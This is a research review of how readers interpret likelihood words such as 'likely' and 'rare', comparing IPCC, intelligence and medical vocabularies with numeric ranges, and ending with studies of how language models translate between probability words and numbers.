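Mandel and Irwin found no benefit or harm from keeping the word once the range was in the sentence. Other studies suggest the word can do harm if its everyday meaning is far from the official one. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks when they read a phrase such as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them much more when a word such as "common" came with it.

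This can be consistent with Mandel and Irwin's result. NATO's range for "likely" is 60 to 90%, which is close to what most people think the word means. But people ordinarily take "common" to mean something like 60%, so a reader who sees it next to "up to 1 in 10" gets two conflicting messages. "Rare" would cause the same problem, because its official meaning in European medicine is far below its everyday one.

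Printing a number beside the word helps readers. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people gave higher and less accurate estimates when they read only words than when they read words and numbers together. The difference was greater for low probabilities, which matter most to risk assessors.

The order of the word and the number may matter too. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, compared forecasts about geological hazards that gave a word, a number, a word followed by a number, or a number followed by a word. As in the experiments with battery life, they asked people which outcome the forecast described, and people who read only the word often chose extreme outcomes. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in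 Scientific Assessments* that "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" led to the same kind of extreme choices as the word alone, while "20% likelihood (unlikely)" led to fewer of them.

Perhaps readers form an impression from whatever comes first and pay less attention to what follows in brackets. Putting the number first takes no extra work, so organisations could reasonably adopt it on modest evidence. But Jenkins and colleagues tested single percentages, and a range such as "20 to 45% (unlikely)" could have a different effect. The climate and intelligence experiments always put the word first, so they may underestimate how much a printed range can help.

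### Why some readers still miss the range

When readers' best estimates fall outside the IPCC's official ranges, the way its table has presented those ranges is a more plausible cause than their nesting. Nesting alone can't push an estimate outside, because even a reader who takes "likely" to mean only 66 to 90% stays inside the official 66 to 100%. The table gave "likely" as "> 66%", which shows only the end of the range closest to 50%. A reader who starts from 66% and adjusts slightly downward will end up outside the range. Wintle and colleagues cite a study by Harris and colleagues in which people's answers were pulled less toward 50% when they saw "66–100%" instead.

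The 2012 and 2014 studies also found that people's interpretations of the IPCC's sentences were related to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. In the 2009 study, people who were more concerned about climate change tended to give higher numbers for "very likely", but not for the other words. The participants in that study came from one university town, so their views may not have differed enough to show a consistent pattern.

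In the 2012 study, including a range in the sentence helped people whatever their politics or views on the environment, so it is useful for sceptical readers too, but it doesn't remove the influence of their beliefs. Mandel and Irwin cite work by Dieckmann and colleagues showing that people tend to interpret numeric ranges in ways that suit their worldview. If a report gives a range of "66 to 100%", a sceptic can settle on 66% and an activist on 95%, and both readings will be consistent with the report.

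Wintle and colleagues found no link between participants' best estimates and whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. They did not ask for views on foreign policy, which would have been a closer equivalent to asking for views on climate change. Most participants also lived outside the United States and may not have had strong feelings about US intelligence judgments.

Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, has a modest effect. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, its correlation with overlap was 0.25, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between people (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Mandel and Irwin found correlations of 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the measure of agreement, and slightly weaker ones for verbal reasoning and willingness to consider opposing views. Some of these correlations may reflect how carefully people read.

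Removing the numbers would not obviously help readers who are bad with numbers. Organisations sometimes justify using words alone by saying that many readers are in this group, but Mandel and Irwin object that these readers also have more trouble than others applying an official list of likelihood words.

Other readers may understand the range but doubt that it represents what the author thinks. Someone who believes that climate scientists exaggerate might read "very likely (over 90%)" and conclude that the authors privately put the chance at 75%. Because the experimenters asked readers what the authors had in mind, they count this answer as a failure to understand the word, although it reflects distrust of the authors.

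A range in brackets can also mislead readers. Suppose an analyst writes that an attack next week is "likely (55 to 80%)". Mandel and Irwin point out that the range only defines the word, but a reader may think it is the analyst's estimate of the chance of this attack. The analyst might have had 75 to 85% in mind, which straddles "likely" and "very likely", and chosen the weaker term. The reader would then think that 55% is possible and 85% is not, when the analyst believed the reverse. Agreement scores can't detect this error, because a reader who makes it still gets a perfect score.

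To reduce the problem, Budescu and colleagues suggested that report writers who know more than the standard range conveys could print a narrower one inside it. One finding might be "likely (66 to 85%)" and another "likely (80 to 90%)". When the researchers tried narrower ranges in the 2009 experiment, people's own ranges narrowed too. For "very likely", the median width fell from 23 points to 11. But readers would have to know whether a range was the standard one or had been set for that finding.

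### Copying and understanding

These experiments may be too easy, because participants have to give a number that is already printed in the question. A person who reads "likely (55 to 80%)" and types in 55 and 80 gets a perfect score for overlap without having thought about the forecast. People in the 2009 study may likewise have given narrower ranges just by repeating the numbers they saw.

One of Wintle and colleagues' results seems to support doubts about whether printing the numbers helps. Participants who saw the ranges in brackets used the official meanings while the ranges were in front of them. But when later asked what each likelihood word meant to them personally, they gave much the same answers as participants who had never seen the ranges.

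Readers who are shown a numeric range for a word may soon go back to their own meaning of it, so organisations need to repeat the ranges throughout a report, not just print them on the first few pages. Returning to their own meanings is a failure only if the aim is to teach people a new vocabulary. A reader who accepts that "likely" means 55 to 80% in a certain report has understood the report, even if they use the word differently elsewhere.

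Copying also can't explain all the results. In the 2014 study, most people answered above 10% after reading "very unlikely (less than 10%)", which hardly anyone would have done if they were mainly copying. In the experiment on cancer side effects, people estimated the probability of the effects and separately rated how likely they seemed. Adding numbers to the words lowered these ratings, so the numbers appear to have changed people's impression of the risk.

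Asking people to use the forecast is a harder test, because they can't pass it by repeating a number. When Jenkins and colleagues asked people to choose an outcome, some who had just read that an event had a 20% chance chose an outcome that never occurred in the data. Their choices suggest that someone can read "unlikely (20% likelihood)", repeat the 20% correctly and still plan as if the event won't happen. Consistency rates above 80%, such as Wintle and colleagues found for bracketed ranges, therefore probably overestimate how well readers would use the information.

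### Reading a judgment and making one

All these experiments tested people who read a finished judgment. An assessor filling in a risk matrix does the opposite and turns a belief into a word. The assessor can use a mapping such as "unlikely" to 20 to 45% only after forming a rough idea of the probability. The experiments didn't test how well people form that idea, or whether two assessors would put the same risk in the same row.

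The closest comparison is a smaller test that Mandel and Irwin ran within their experiment. Many risk matrices list likelihood words in order without numbers, so they gave half of the people who saw only words in the forecast a version of NATO's list without the ranges. Overlap was 33% for this group and 40% for those who saw the full list, and the two groups' best estimates did not differ significantly. This suggests that adding ranges to a matrix's key does little for someone who later reads only the word "unlikely" in a report. It might help assessors more, because they have the key in front of them when they choose a row.

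There is less evidence about how the numbers affect the people who write the judgments. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which Alan Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers after its likelihood words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they worried that the numbers would look like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments they were making. This suggests that the practice is workable, but the report comes from Barnes, who promoted the numbers, and the trial had no comparison group.

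Writers may also have reasons to prefer a vague word. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose between words and precise numbers to convey an estimate. In one, members of the public described the probabilities of abstract events. In the other, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. Senders used language strategically when they had an incentive to persuade. An assessor who wants a project to go ahead has a similar incentive to call its risks "unlikely" and leave out the number. Requiring every likelihood word to come with its range would make this harder, but the assessor could still choose a likelihood rating that is too low.

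## Fitting the ranges to ordinary usage, or using numbers alone

Readers who see "less than 10%" printed beside "very unlikely" have to set aside what the phrase already means to them, and many don't. An organisation could avoid this conflict by choosing a range that matches what readers already take the phrase to mean, or by dropping the phrase and giving only the number.

### Ranges drawn from climate readers

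Ho and colleagues tested whether ranges taken from ordinary usage matched new readers' interpretations better than the IPCC's ranges did. They reused answers from the 24-country climate experiment, in which about 340 Americans had given a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate for four phrases shown on their own, not in a sentence. They used two methods to turn these answers into a range for each phrase.

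The peak value method uses only people's best estimates. For two neighbouring phrases, such as "very unlikely" and "unlikely", the researchers plotted how many people chose each number and set the boundary where the two distributions crossed. The membership method sets the boundary where the averaged membership functions cross, so it also uses people's lowest and highest values.

| Phrase | IPCC | Peak value method | Membership method |
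|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65 to 100% | 75 to 100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45 to 65% | 40 to 75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15 to 45% | 15 to 40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15% |

The fitted range for "very likely" starts at 65 or 75%, below the IPCC's 90%. The range for "likely" extends below 50%, so an event could be called "likely" when it probably won't happen. This is partly because the vocabulary has only four phrases and none for an even chance, so "likely" and "unlikely" together cover the middle of the scale.

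The researchers then checked the ranges against best estimates from people in the United Kingdom and Australia, who had read the phrases in IPCC sentences and could look at the IPCC's table. These were the consistency rates:

| Country | IPCC ranges | Peak value method | Membership method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 27% | 44% | 50% |
| Australia | 25% | 41% | 45% |

These country figures average 42.5% for the peak value method and 47.5% for the membership method, but the paper's text gives 40% and 43%. The supplement by Ho and colleagues repeats the lower figures without explaining the difference. With either set, the fitted ranges score at least 14 percentage points higher than the IPCC's. The fitted ranges are wider, but that explains little of the gap, since random answers would land in the right fitted range 25% of the time and in the right IPCC range about 22% of the time.

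The British and Australian readers never saw the fitted ranges, so their scores rose because the researchers had moved the ranges, not because they understood the forecasts better. Fitted ranges help readers only if they lead authors to choose different words. Suppose a reader takes "very likely" to mean 78% and "likely" to mean 60%. If the authors think a finding has an 80% chance of being true, under the IPCC's list they must write "likely", and the reader's estimate is 20 points too low. Under the fitted list they would write "very likely", and the estimate would be only 2 points too low. But if they think the chance is 97%, they would write "very likely" under either list, and the estimate would be 19 points too low.

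At least half of the best estimates also fell outside the fitted ranges. People disagree about what the words mean, so no single set of ranges can match everyone's usage.

### Ranges drawn from intelligence analysts

In a second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each multiple of 10% fitted eight phrases. Ho and colleagues built a vocabulary from the ratings and tested it on 27 British analysts, who did a similar task. By mistake, the British analysts rated "highly unlikely" instead of "very unlikely", so the researchers used one as a stand-in for the other. The table compares the official US ranges with those from the membership method:

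| Phrase | US range | Fitted range | British analysts inside US range | British analysts inside fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1 to 5% | 0 to 10% | 0% | 76% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% | 10 to 20% | 80% | 76% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% | 20 to 40% | 63% | 63% |
| Probably | 55 to 80% | 50 to 80% | 84% | 68% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% | 80 to 90% | 79% | 75% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% | 90 to 100% | 12% | 96% |

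The published averages are 53% for the US list and 79% for the fitted one. The 79% includes "even chance", which the researchers assumed everyone would read correctly. Without it, the fitted list averages 76%.

The fitted lists' whole advantage comes from the two phrases at the ends of the scale, "remote chance" and "almost certain". When Ho and colleagues dropped those two, leaving five phrases, the US list scored 81% and the fitted lists scored 78% and 79%.

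Even the advantage at the ends may be partly due to how the researchers asked the question. If the British analysts also rated only multiples of 10%, hardly any could have answered between 1 and 5%, whatever they thought "remote chance" meant. An analyst with 3% in mind would have had to choose 0 or 10%, and both are inside the fitted range.

The method for setting the ranges also matters. With all the phrases included, the peak value method averaged only 58%, partly because it gave "very likely" a range of only 75 to 80%. An older list from the UK's Defence Intelligence had similarly narrow ranges, such as 15 to 20% for "unlikely". For most phrases, the British analysts agreed more with the American list than with the British one.

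Wintle and colleagues later fitted ranges for the seven US phrases to the answers of 809 members of the public, and the fitted ranges were fairly close to the official ones. People put "unlikely" at 22% on average and "likely" at 75%, both inside the US ranges. Their answers differed from the list mainly at the extremes, where they gave "almost no chance" a higher number and "almost certainly" a lower one. So the case for redrawing ranges is much stronger for the IPCC's list than for the US list.

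### No ordinary word for one in a thousand

Fitted vocabularies work worst for rare events. Their lowest category runs from 0 to 10 or 15%, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 gets the same phrase as a chance of 1 in 10. A vocabulary based on usage can't divide that category further, because people don't distinguish between the phrases for low probabilities. The Canadian analysts' average curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were practically identical, and the British analysts' best-fitting number for "remote chance" averaged 17%, though a few very high answers may have raised it.

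Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for chances of 0 to 5%, or even 0 to 1%. That would mean going back to assigning ranges instead of fitting them to ordinary usage, at the end of the scale where readers follow assigned ranges least. A longer list might also be harder to use. Wintle and colleagues warn that people may struggle to remember or tell apart more than seven phrases, and that they tend to come up with only five or six on their own.

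Fitted ranges also depend on the setting in which researchers collect the answers. Ho and colleagues note that people might read "unlikely" differently when it describes a side effect of an ordinary painkiller than when it describes a side effect of an experimental treatment for a deadly disease. They recommend a separate vocabulary for each application. An organisation whose risk register covers both late deliveries and chemical fires would then need several vocabularies, and readers would have to know which one applied to each entry.

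### Translating one person's words into another's

Since people are fairly consistent in their own use of likelihood words, an organisation could also keep a vocabulary for each person and translate between them. Karelitz and Budescu explored this in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (2004). Suppose Anna's membership function for "doubtful" peaks at 15%, while her colleague Ben's peaks at 35% for "doubtful" and at 15% for "unlikely". When Anna writes "doubtful", a program that stores both people's functions could show Ben "unlikely". A simpler version could use only each person's ranking of the words, because phrases with the same rank tend to have similar meanings.

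This could work for two people who exchange forecasts every week, but not for a public report, whose authors can't measure every reader's vocabulary. The curves might also be wrong for a particular sentence, since an event's severity and base rate change how people read a word. Once the program has recorded that Anna's "doubtful" means about 15%, it could simply show Ben "15%".

### What rounding to words costs

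In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that an invasion by Cuban exiles would bring down Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Gray later regretted not insisting on figures.

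Many analysts still object that numbers suggest more precision than their forecasts have. A leading textbook on intelligence asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". If the extra detail is only noise, rounding forecasts to broad categories should do no harm, and might even help by restraining overconfident forecasters.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave numeric probabilities for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts by squared error, so lower scores are better. For example, a 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

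They then moved every forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and scored it again. Seven categories matched the official US likelihood words. Three stood for low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. Two stood for phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not. This is how much the average error rose:

| Categories | All forecasters | Top 2% of forecasters |
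|---|---|---|
| Official US words | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 562% |

The figures for the top forecasters look large partly because their original errors were tiny. Their median increases were 1.7%, 10%, 55% and 142%.

For most forecasters, then, the official US words lose very little information. As for the textbook's question, the difference is small near the middle of the scale. When the researchers used seven equal categories, rounding forecasts in the middle one raised the average error by only 1.3%. The case for numbers is strongest when the alternative is vaguer language, such as a bare "we judge", or when the forecasters are very good.

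But the calculation assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its official range. Readers often don't, so the total loss between the forecaster's belief and the reader's number is probably larger. The forecasters also didn't choose any words, and they might not have chosen the ones their numbers implied.

The top forecasters lost much less accuracy with the official words than with seven equal categories because the official list has narrow categories at the ends. Rounding a 2% forecast to the midpoint of a 0 to 14% category turns it into 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.0049, about twelve times as much. Among the top forecasters, rounding forecasts in that lowest category raised the average error by 86%. A vocabulary fitted to ordinary usage has a bottom category of about the same width, so it can lose the small distinctions that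 the best forecasters can make.

Less skilled forecasters benefited less reliably from those distinctions. Across all forecasters, rounding within the lowest category made the average score 3.4% worse but the median slightly better. Asking everyone for exact small percentages could add noise as well as information.

The questions were also easier to judge than many risks. Each had a definite outcome, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Nearly a fifth of the estimates were exactly 0 or 100%. The tournament is good evidence that people can distinguish finer degrees of probability than seven words allow when forecasting a few months ahead, but it doesn't show that they can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance over many years.

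### The fear of being scored

Numbers also make it easier to measure a forecaster's accuracy, which may be one reason intelligence agencies resist them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, note that agencies seldom track whether their forecasts come true, and that some may worry about what the results would show. The two scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian unit where Barnes had introduced numbers beside the likelihood words.

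The analysts were right in 94% of cases, counting a chance above 50% as a prediction that the event would happen and a chance of 50% or below as a prediction that it wouldn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting. The two studies used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone.

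The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than they predicted, and events they called improbable happened less often. Mandel and Barnes applied a simple correction, for example treating 75% as 90% and 10% as 0. This cut the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Applying this correction to rare disasters would be dangerous, because readers would treat any event given a 10% chance as impossible. The unit's scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so these scores can't show whether the analysts could distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.5% one.

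Numbers alone didn't make every forecast checkable. About 20% of the numeric forecasts had unclear outcomes, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event precisely enough. About 16% of all forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit thought too vague to convert into one.

Organisations can also measure the accuracy of forecasts expressed in words, provided that each word has a fixed numeric meaning. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and converted the likelihood words into numbers for the 2,013 they could code. These forecasts were again accurate but underconfident. The researchers found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

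Other officials make the opposite mistake. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. A manager who receives only the word "likely" can't easily tell which of these mistakes an analyst makes, or whether training has helped.

Numbers don't reliably protect a forecaster's reputation, since in the experiments by Collins and Mandel they helped only when an "unlikely" event happened.

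### What readers and analysts prefer

Organisations sometimes defend likelihood words on the grounds that their readers prefer them. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested this in two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants. Most non-experts preferred numbers. The 41 intelligence analysts in the first experiment were split about evenly, but most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

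The analysts may have answered partly as writers of estimates. Teigen describes a "communication preference paradox", in which people prefer to give estimates in words but to receive them as numbers. The preference for numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely, so readers might like a number for the chance of rain tomorrow but distrust a figure of 37% for a coup within ten years.

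Irwin and Mandel also asked people for a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for "likely" and "unlikely", with other tasks between the questions. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent numbers. This is a problem for fitted vocabularies too, because the membership method needs these three numbers. Ho and colleagues had asked for all three together and discarded answers in which the best estimate lay outside the bounds, so their data probably make people's understanding of the words look more consistent than it is.

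Ho and colleagues point out that numbers can be ambiguous too, since a reader can take a single figure to mean "exactly", "about", "at least" or "at most" that amount. Mandel and Irwin found no gain from dropping "likely" or "unlikely" once readers could see a range, so the main reason to drop a word is that its everyday meaning conflicts with the number, as with "rare".

Some organisations have considered pictures as an alternative to words and numbers. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts that linked 12 people to an insurgent group. Each link indicated the probability that the person was a member, using a likelihood word, the line's darkness or its thickness. The participants distinguished probabilities better with words than with thickness, and about equally well with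 words and darkness. They disagreed a great deal in all three formats. Nobody had told them whether a darker line meant a higher probability, so a key might have helped, but it would have the same problem as a separate table of likelihood words.

### Numeric ranges as a middle course

A forecaster who can't defend 70% may still be able to defend "60 to 80%". This range gives the forecaster's estimate for the event, unlike a bracketed range that only defines a word. It can also be as wide as the evidence requires, which answers much of the objection about false precision. The European Food Safety Authority tested wordings such as "66–90% chance" and "about 80% chance" on the public, and Hart and colleagues report that people generally found the more concise statements easier to understand.

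Teigen reports that readers see a narrow range as a sign of knowledge, although many also realise that a wide one is more likely to be correct. In fields that people consider hard to predict, a precise forecast can seem less trustworthy than a vague one. Most of this research used ranges of amounts, such as a temperature rise of 1.5 to 5 °C, so people may respond differently to ranges of probability.

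Stating uncertainty in numbers may also make it seem smaller than stating it in words. In an experiment across several countries, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people saw a message as more uncertain when it included a statement of uncertainty, but numerical statements had less than half the effect of verbal ones. A forecaster who replaces "we are very unsure" with a range may therefore sound more certain than intended.

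People also tend to treat all values inside a range as equally likely. This does little harm for a range such as 60 to 80%, because most readers will act on something near 70%, but it can do much more harm when probabilities are small. Suppose an engineer's best estimate of the chance of a dam failure is 0.1%, but she thinks it could be ten times lower or higher. She might write "0.01 to 1%". A reader who takes the middle of that range will plan for about 0.5%, five times her best estimate. She can prevent this by including her best estimate, as in "about 0.1%, and between 0.01 and 1%".

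## How language models read and use likelihood words

A likelihood word may now pass through a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, before a person reads it. An assessor can ask a model to draft a risk assessment from rough notes, and a manager can ask another model to summarize forty pages in one. At either step, the model may keep the assessor's word, replace it or leave it out. Ballon gives an invented example in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*. A doctor notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", by which she means 1 or 2%, and a model turns her note into an email that warns the patient of "a meaningful risk".

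Researchers have mostly tested models on single words and short sentences, not on whole risk assessments. Their experiments show what number a model attaches to a word and which word it picks for a number.

### The number a model gives for a word

Early language models could barely match likelihood words to probabilities. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on descriptions of everyday scenes. Each scene came with two conclusions, and the test was whether a model could pick the one with the fitting likelihood word over the one with a wrong word. Without extra training, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

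Newer models do much better. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The prompt asked how likely an event described by the word was to happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 50 meant a coin flip. Each model answered ten times per word. They compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected.

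On average, the models put the words in the same order as people. They gave almost exactly the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but somewhat higher figures for most other words. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people, so the models' figures for these two words are about five points higher on average. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference is between one and two points. The models' numbers are higher at both ends of the scale, so this isn't the regressive reading found in the climate experiments.

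The evidence that models raise the numbers for negative words such as "unlikely" more than for positive words is only suggestive, although the paper's abstract emphasises the negative words. The extra shift had a mean of 2.1 points and a median of 0.9, and the two statistical tests were borderline (p = 0.05 and p = 0.067). When the models also had to explain their answers, the extra shift was no longer significant.

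The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people put at about 37%. The human average is a poor target because it falls between the word's two meanings. The prompt also mentioned a coin flip, which may have pulled the models towards 50%. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025), four chatbots answered questions about medical risks and put "possible" at 30% on average, below the human figure. The individual chatbots ranged from 14% to 56%.

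Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more stable between runs, but it also made models differ more from each other and sometimes caused new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave answers from near zero to 90% for "impossible". Another model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the text of the question.

### Whether models agree with people

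Two earlier studies of GPT-4 seem to contradict each other. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models with the 123 people in the University of Illinois survey and found that GPT-4 differed significantly from them on 12 of 17 expressions. The medians were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but equal for "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-3.5, an older model, differed on 11 expressions and was usually closer to people. But Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 23 phrases at least as well as people agreed with one another.

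Both results can be true because people disagree so much. Suppose people's answers for "likely" range from 55 to 90%, with a median of 70%. A model that always answers 80% is closer to the median than many people are, so it looks like an ordinary reader. But a test with enough answers will show that the model differs from people as a group.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* that models' answers varied much less than people's. An author who asks a model how the public will understand "unlikely" may therefore get a good estimate of the average without learning how widely readers differ, including that a minority read the word as 50%.

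Translation can cause larger errors. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65.

### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether a model is consistent when it converts numbers to words and words back to numbers. In their round-trip test, they gave a model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and then "somewhat unlikely" into 35, the error is 8 points.

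For trial i, let xᵢ be the starting number and yᵢ the number that comes back. The model's score is the average error over N trials:

average error = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The researchers drew 30 starting numbers at random for each model and ran each number five times, giving 150 runs per model (N = 150). A perfect score is 0. A model that always answered 50 would score about 25, because the starting numbers' distances from 50 are spread about evenly between 0 and 50. Any model that scores above 25 does worse than this.

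Even a perfectly consistent model will have some error if it uses only a few numbers. The best way to place k numbers is to space them evenly, each in the middle of a band 100/k points wide. The average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, so the lowest possible average error is 25/k points. By the same formula, two people who agreed perfectly on seven words that covered equal ranges would still be off by 25/7, or about 3.6 points, on average.

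| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Lowest possible error (25/k) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Gemma4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

GPT-5.5's error was therefore close to what two people would get if they used seven words and agreed exactly on what each one meant. Four of the 19 models did worse than if they had always answered 50. To test whether each model's error could be due to chance, the researchers randomly re-paired its starting numbers with the numbers that came back. For Mistral-7B, about one shuffle in ten produced an error at least as low as the real one, so its answers may have been unrelated to the starting numbers.

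Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same company. This matters because an organisation that summarises thousands of risk entries may choose a small model to save money. Companies have released newer models since the test, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

The round-trip test measures whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether people understand it. A model that always used "likely" for a 20% chance, and always turned "likely" back into 20%, would score well but mislead readers. The test is also a poor measure of how models handle rare events. The starting numbers were whole numbers spread across the scale, so few were near zero. A model that turned 1% into 5% would add only four percentage points of error, even though 5% is five times as high.

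### Choosing a word for a prediction

A language model might have to put a forecasting program's output into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated this with nine models. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities clustered around a central value between 5% and 95%, like those a program might produce for a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to pick one of seven likelihood words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

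GPT-5.4 always picked the same word for the same input and moved up the list as the probability rose. When the researchers compared its choices with published ranges, including the IPCC's, the central value was on average 8 percentage points from the middle of the chosen word's range. Most of the other models were 24 to 41 points off, though most were also much smaller than GPT-5.4. All nine models tended to choose words that overstated the probability.

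The models also had to describe how uncertain the prediction was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". All of them, including GPT-5.4, did much worse at this. They mostly chose phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the 100 probabilities were tightly clustered or more spread out. Giving them the central value and a measure of the spread didn't help, so faulty arithmetic was not the main problem.

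But this part of the test may have been unfair. Even in the most spread-out sets, about 95% of the probabilities lay within 14 points of the average. Nobody had told the models how much spread counts as "highly uncertain", so a careful person might also have chosen a middling phrase for every set. The result is better evidence that words for confidence lack agreed meanings than that models can't recognise uncertainty.

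### When the model disagrees with the speaker

A model that summarises an assessment should report what the assessor thinks, even if the model's training text suggests otherwise. Belem and colleagues tested whether models can separate a speaker's belief from what the models learned in training. They wrote sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked for the probability from the speaker's point of view. They tested 10 models and 94 people on 14 likelihood expressions.

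Some of the statements were about private matters, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, which neither a model nor a stranger could know. For these, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than individual people typically did. Other statements were easy trivia, half of them true and half false. A likelihood word should mean the same in both cases, but the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap varied greatly between words and reached almost 50 points for "possible".

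The researchers repeated the test with 400 statements from school science. Nine of the ten models again gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points. Readers in the weather experiments made a similar mistake when they let their own idea of how common snow was influence how they read a forecaster's word.

The content of a claim can also affect how a model conveys likelihood when it writes. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something was "probable". ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" humans are the main driver of climate change, but for the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, its headline mentioned only a "possible link".

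Many editors would welcome the weaker headline, because the claim about vaccines is false. But in a risk assessment, the same kind of change could hide a warning. If an assessor calls an unfamiliar failure "probable" and most of the text a model learned from treats such failures as far-fetched, the model's summary may say "possible". The manager would then mistake the model's wording for the assessor's judgement. One pair of headlines can't show how often this happens, and the models were from 2024, but a manager can guard against it by checking the summary's likelihood words against the original.

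Ballon reports that Mayank Kejriwal, who worked with Tang, wants systems to ask what a user means by a vague word or say how they interpret it. Numeric ranges beside the words would also make a change easier to notice.

### No shared range for rare events

A model that matches ordinary usage also copies its weakness at the low end of the scale, where people have no agreed words for chances below about 1%. Jackson and colleagues asked four chatbots in March 2025 what "rare" and other words meant for medical risks:

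| Word | People's average | Chatbots' average | Lowest and highest chatbot | Official EU range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6 to 6.0% | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 11.8% | 9.5 to 15.0% | 0.1 to 1% |
| Common | 59% | 36.2% | 16.5 to 65.5% | 1 to 10% |

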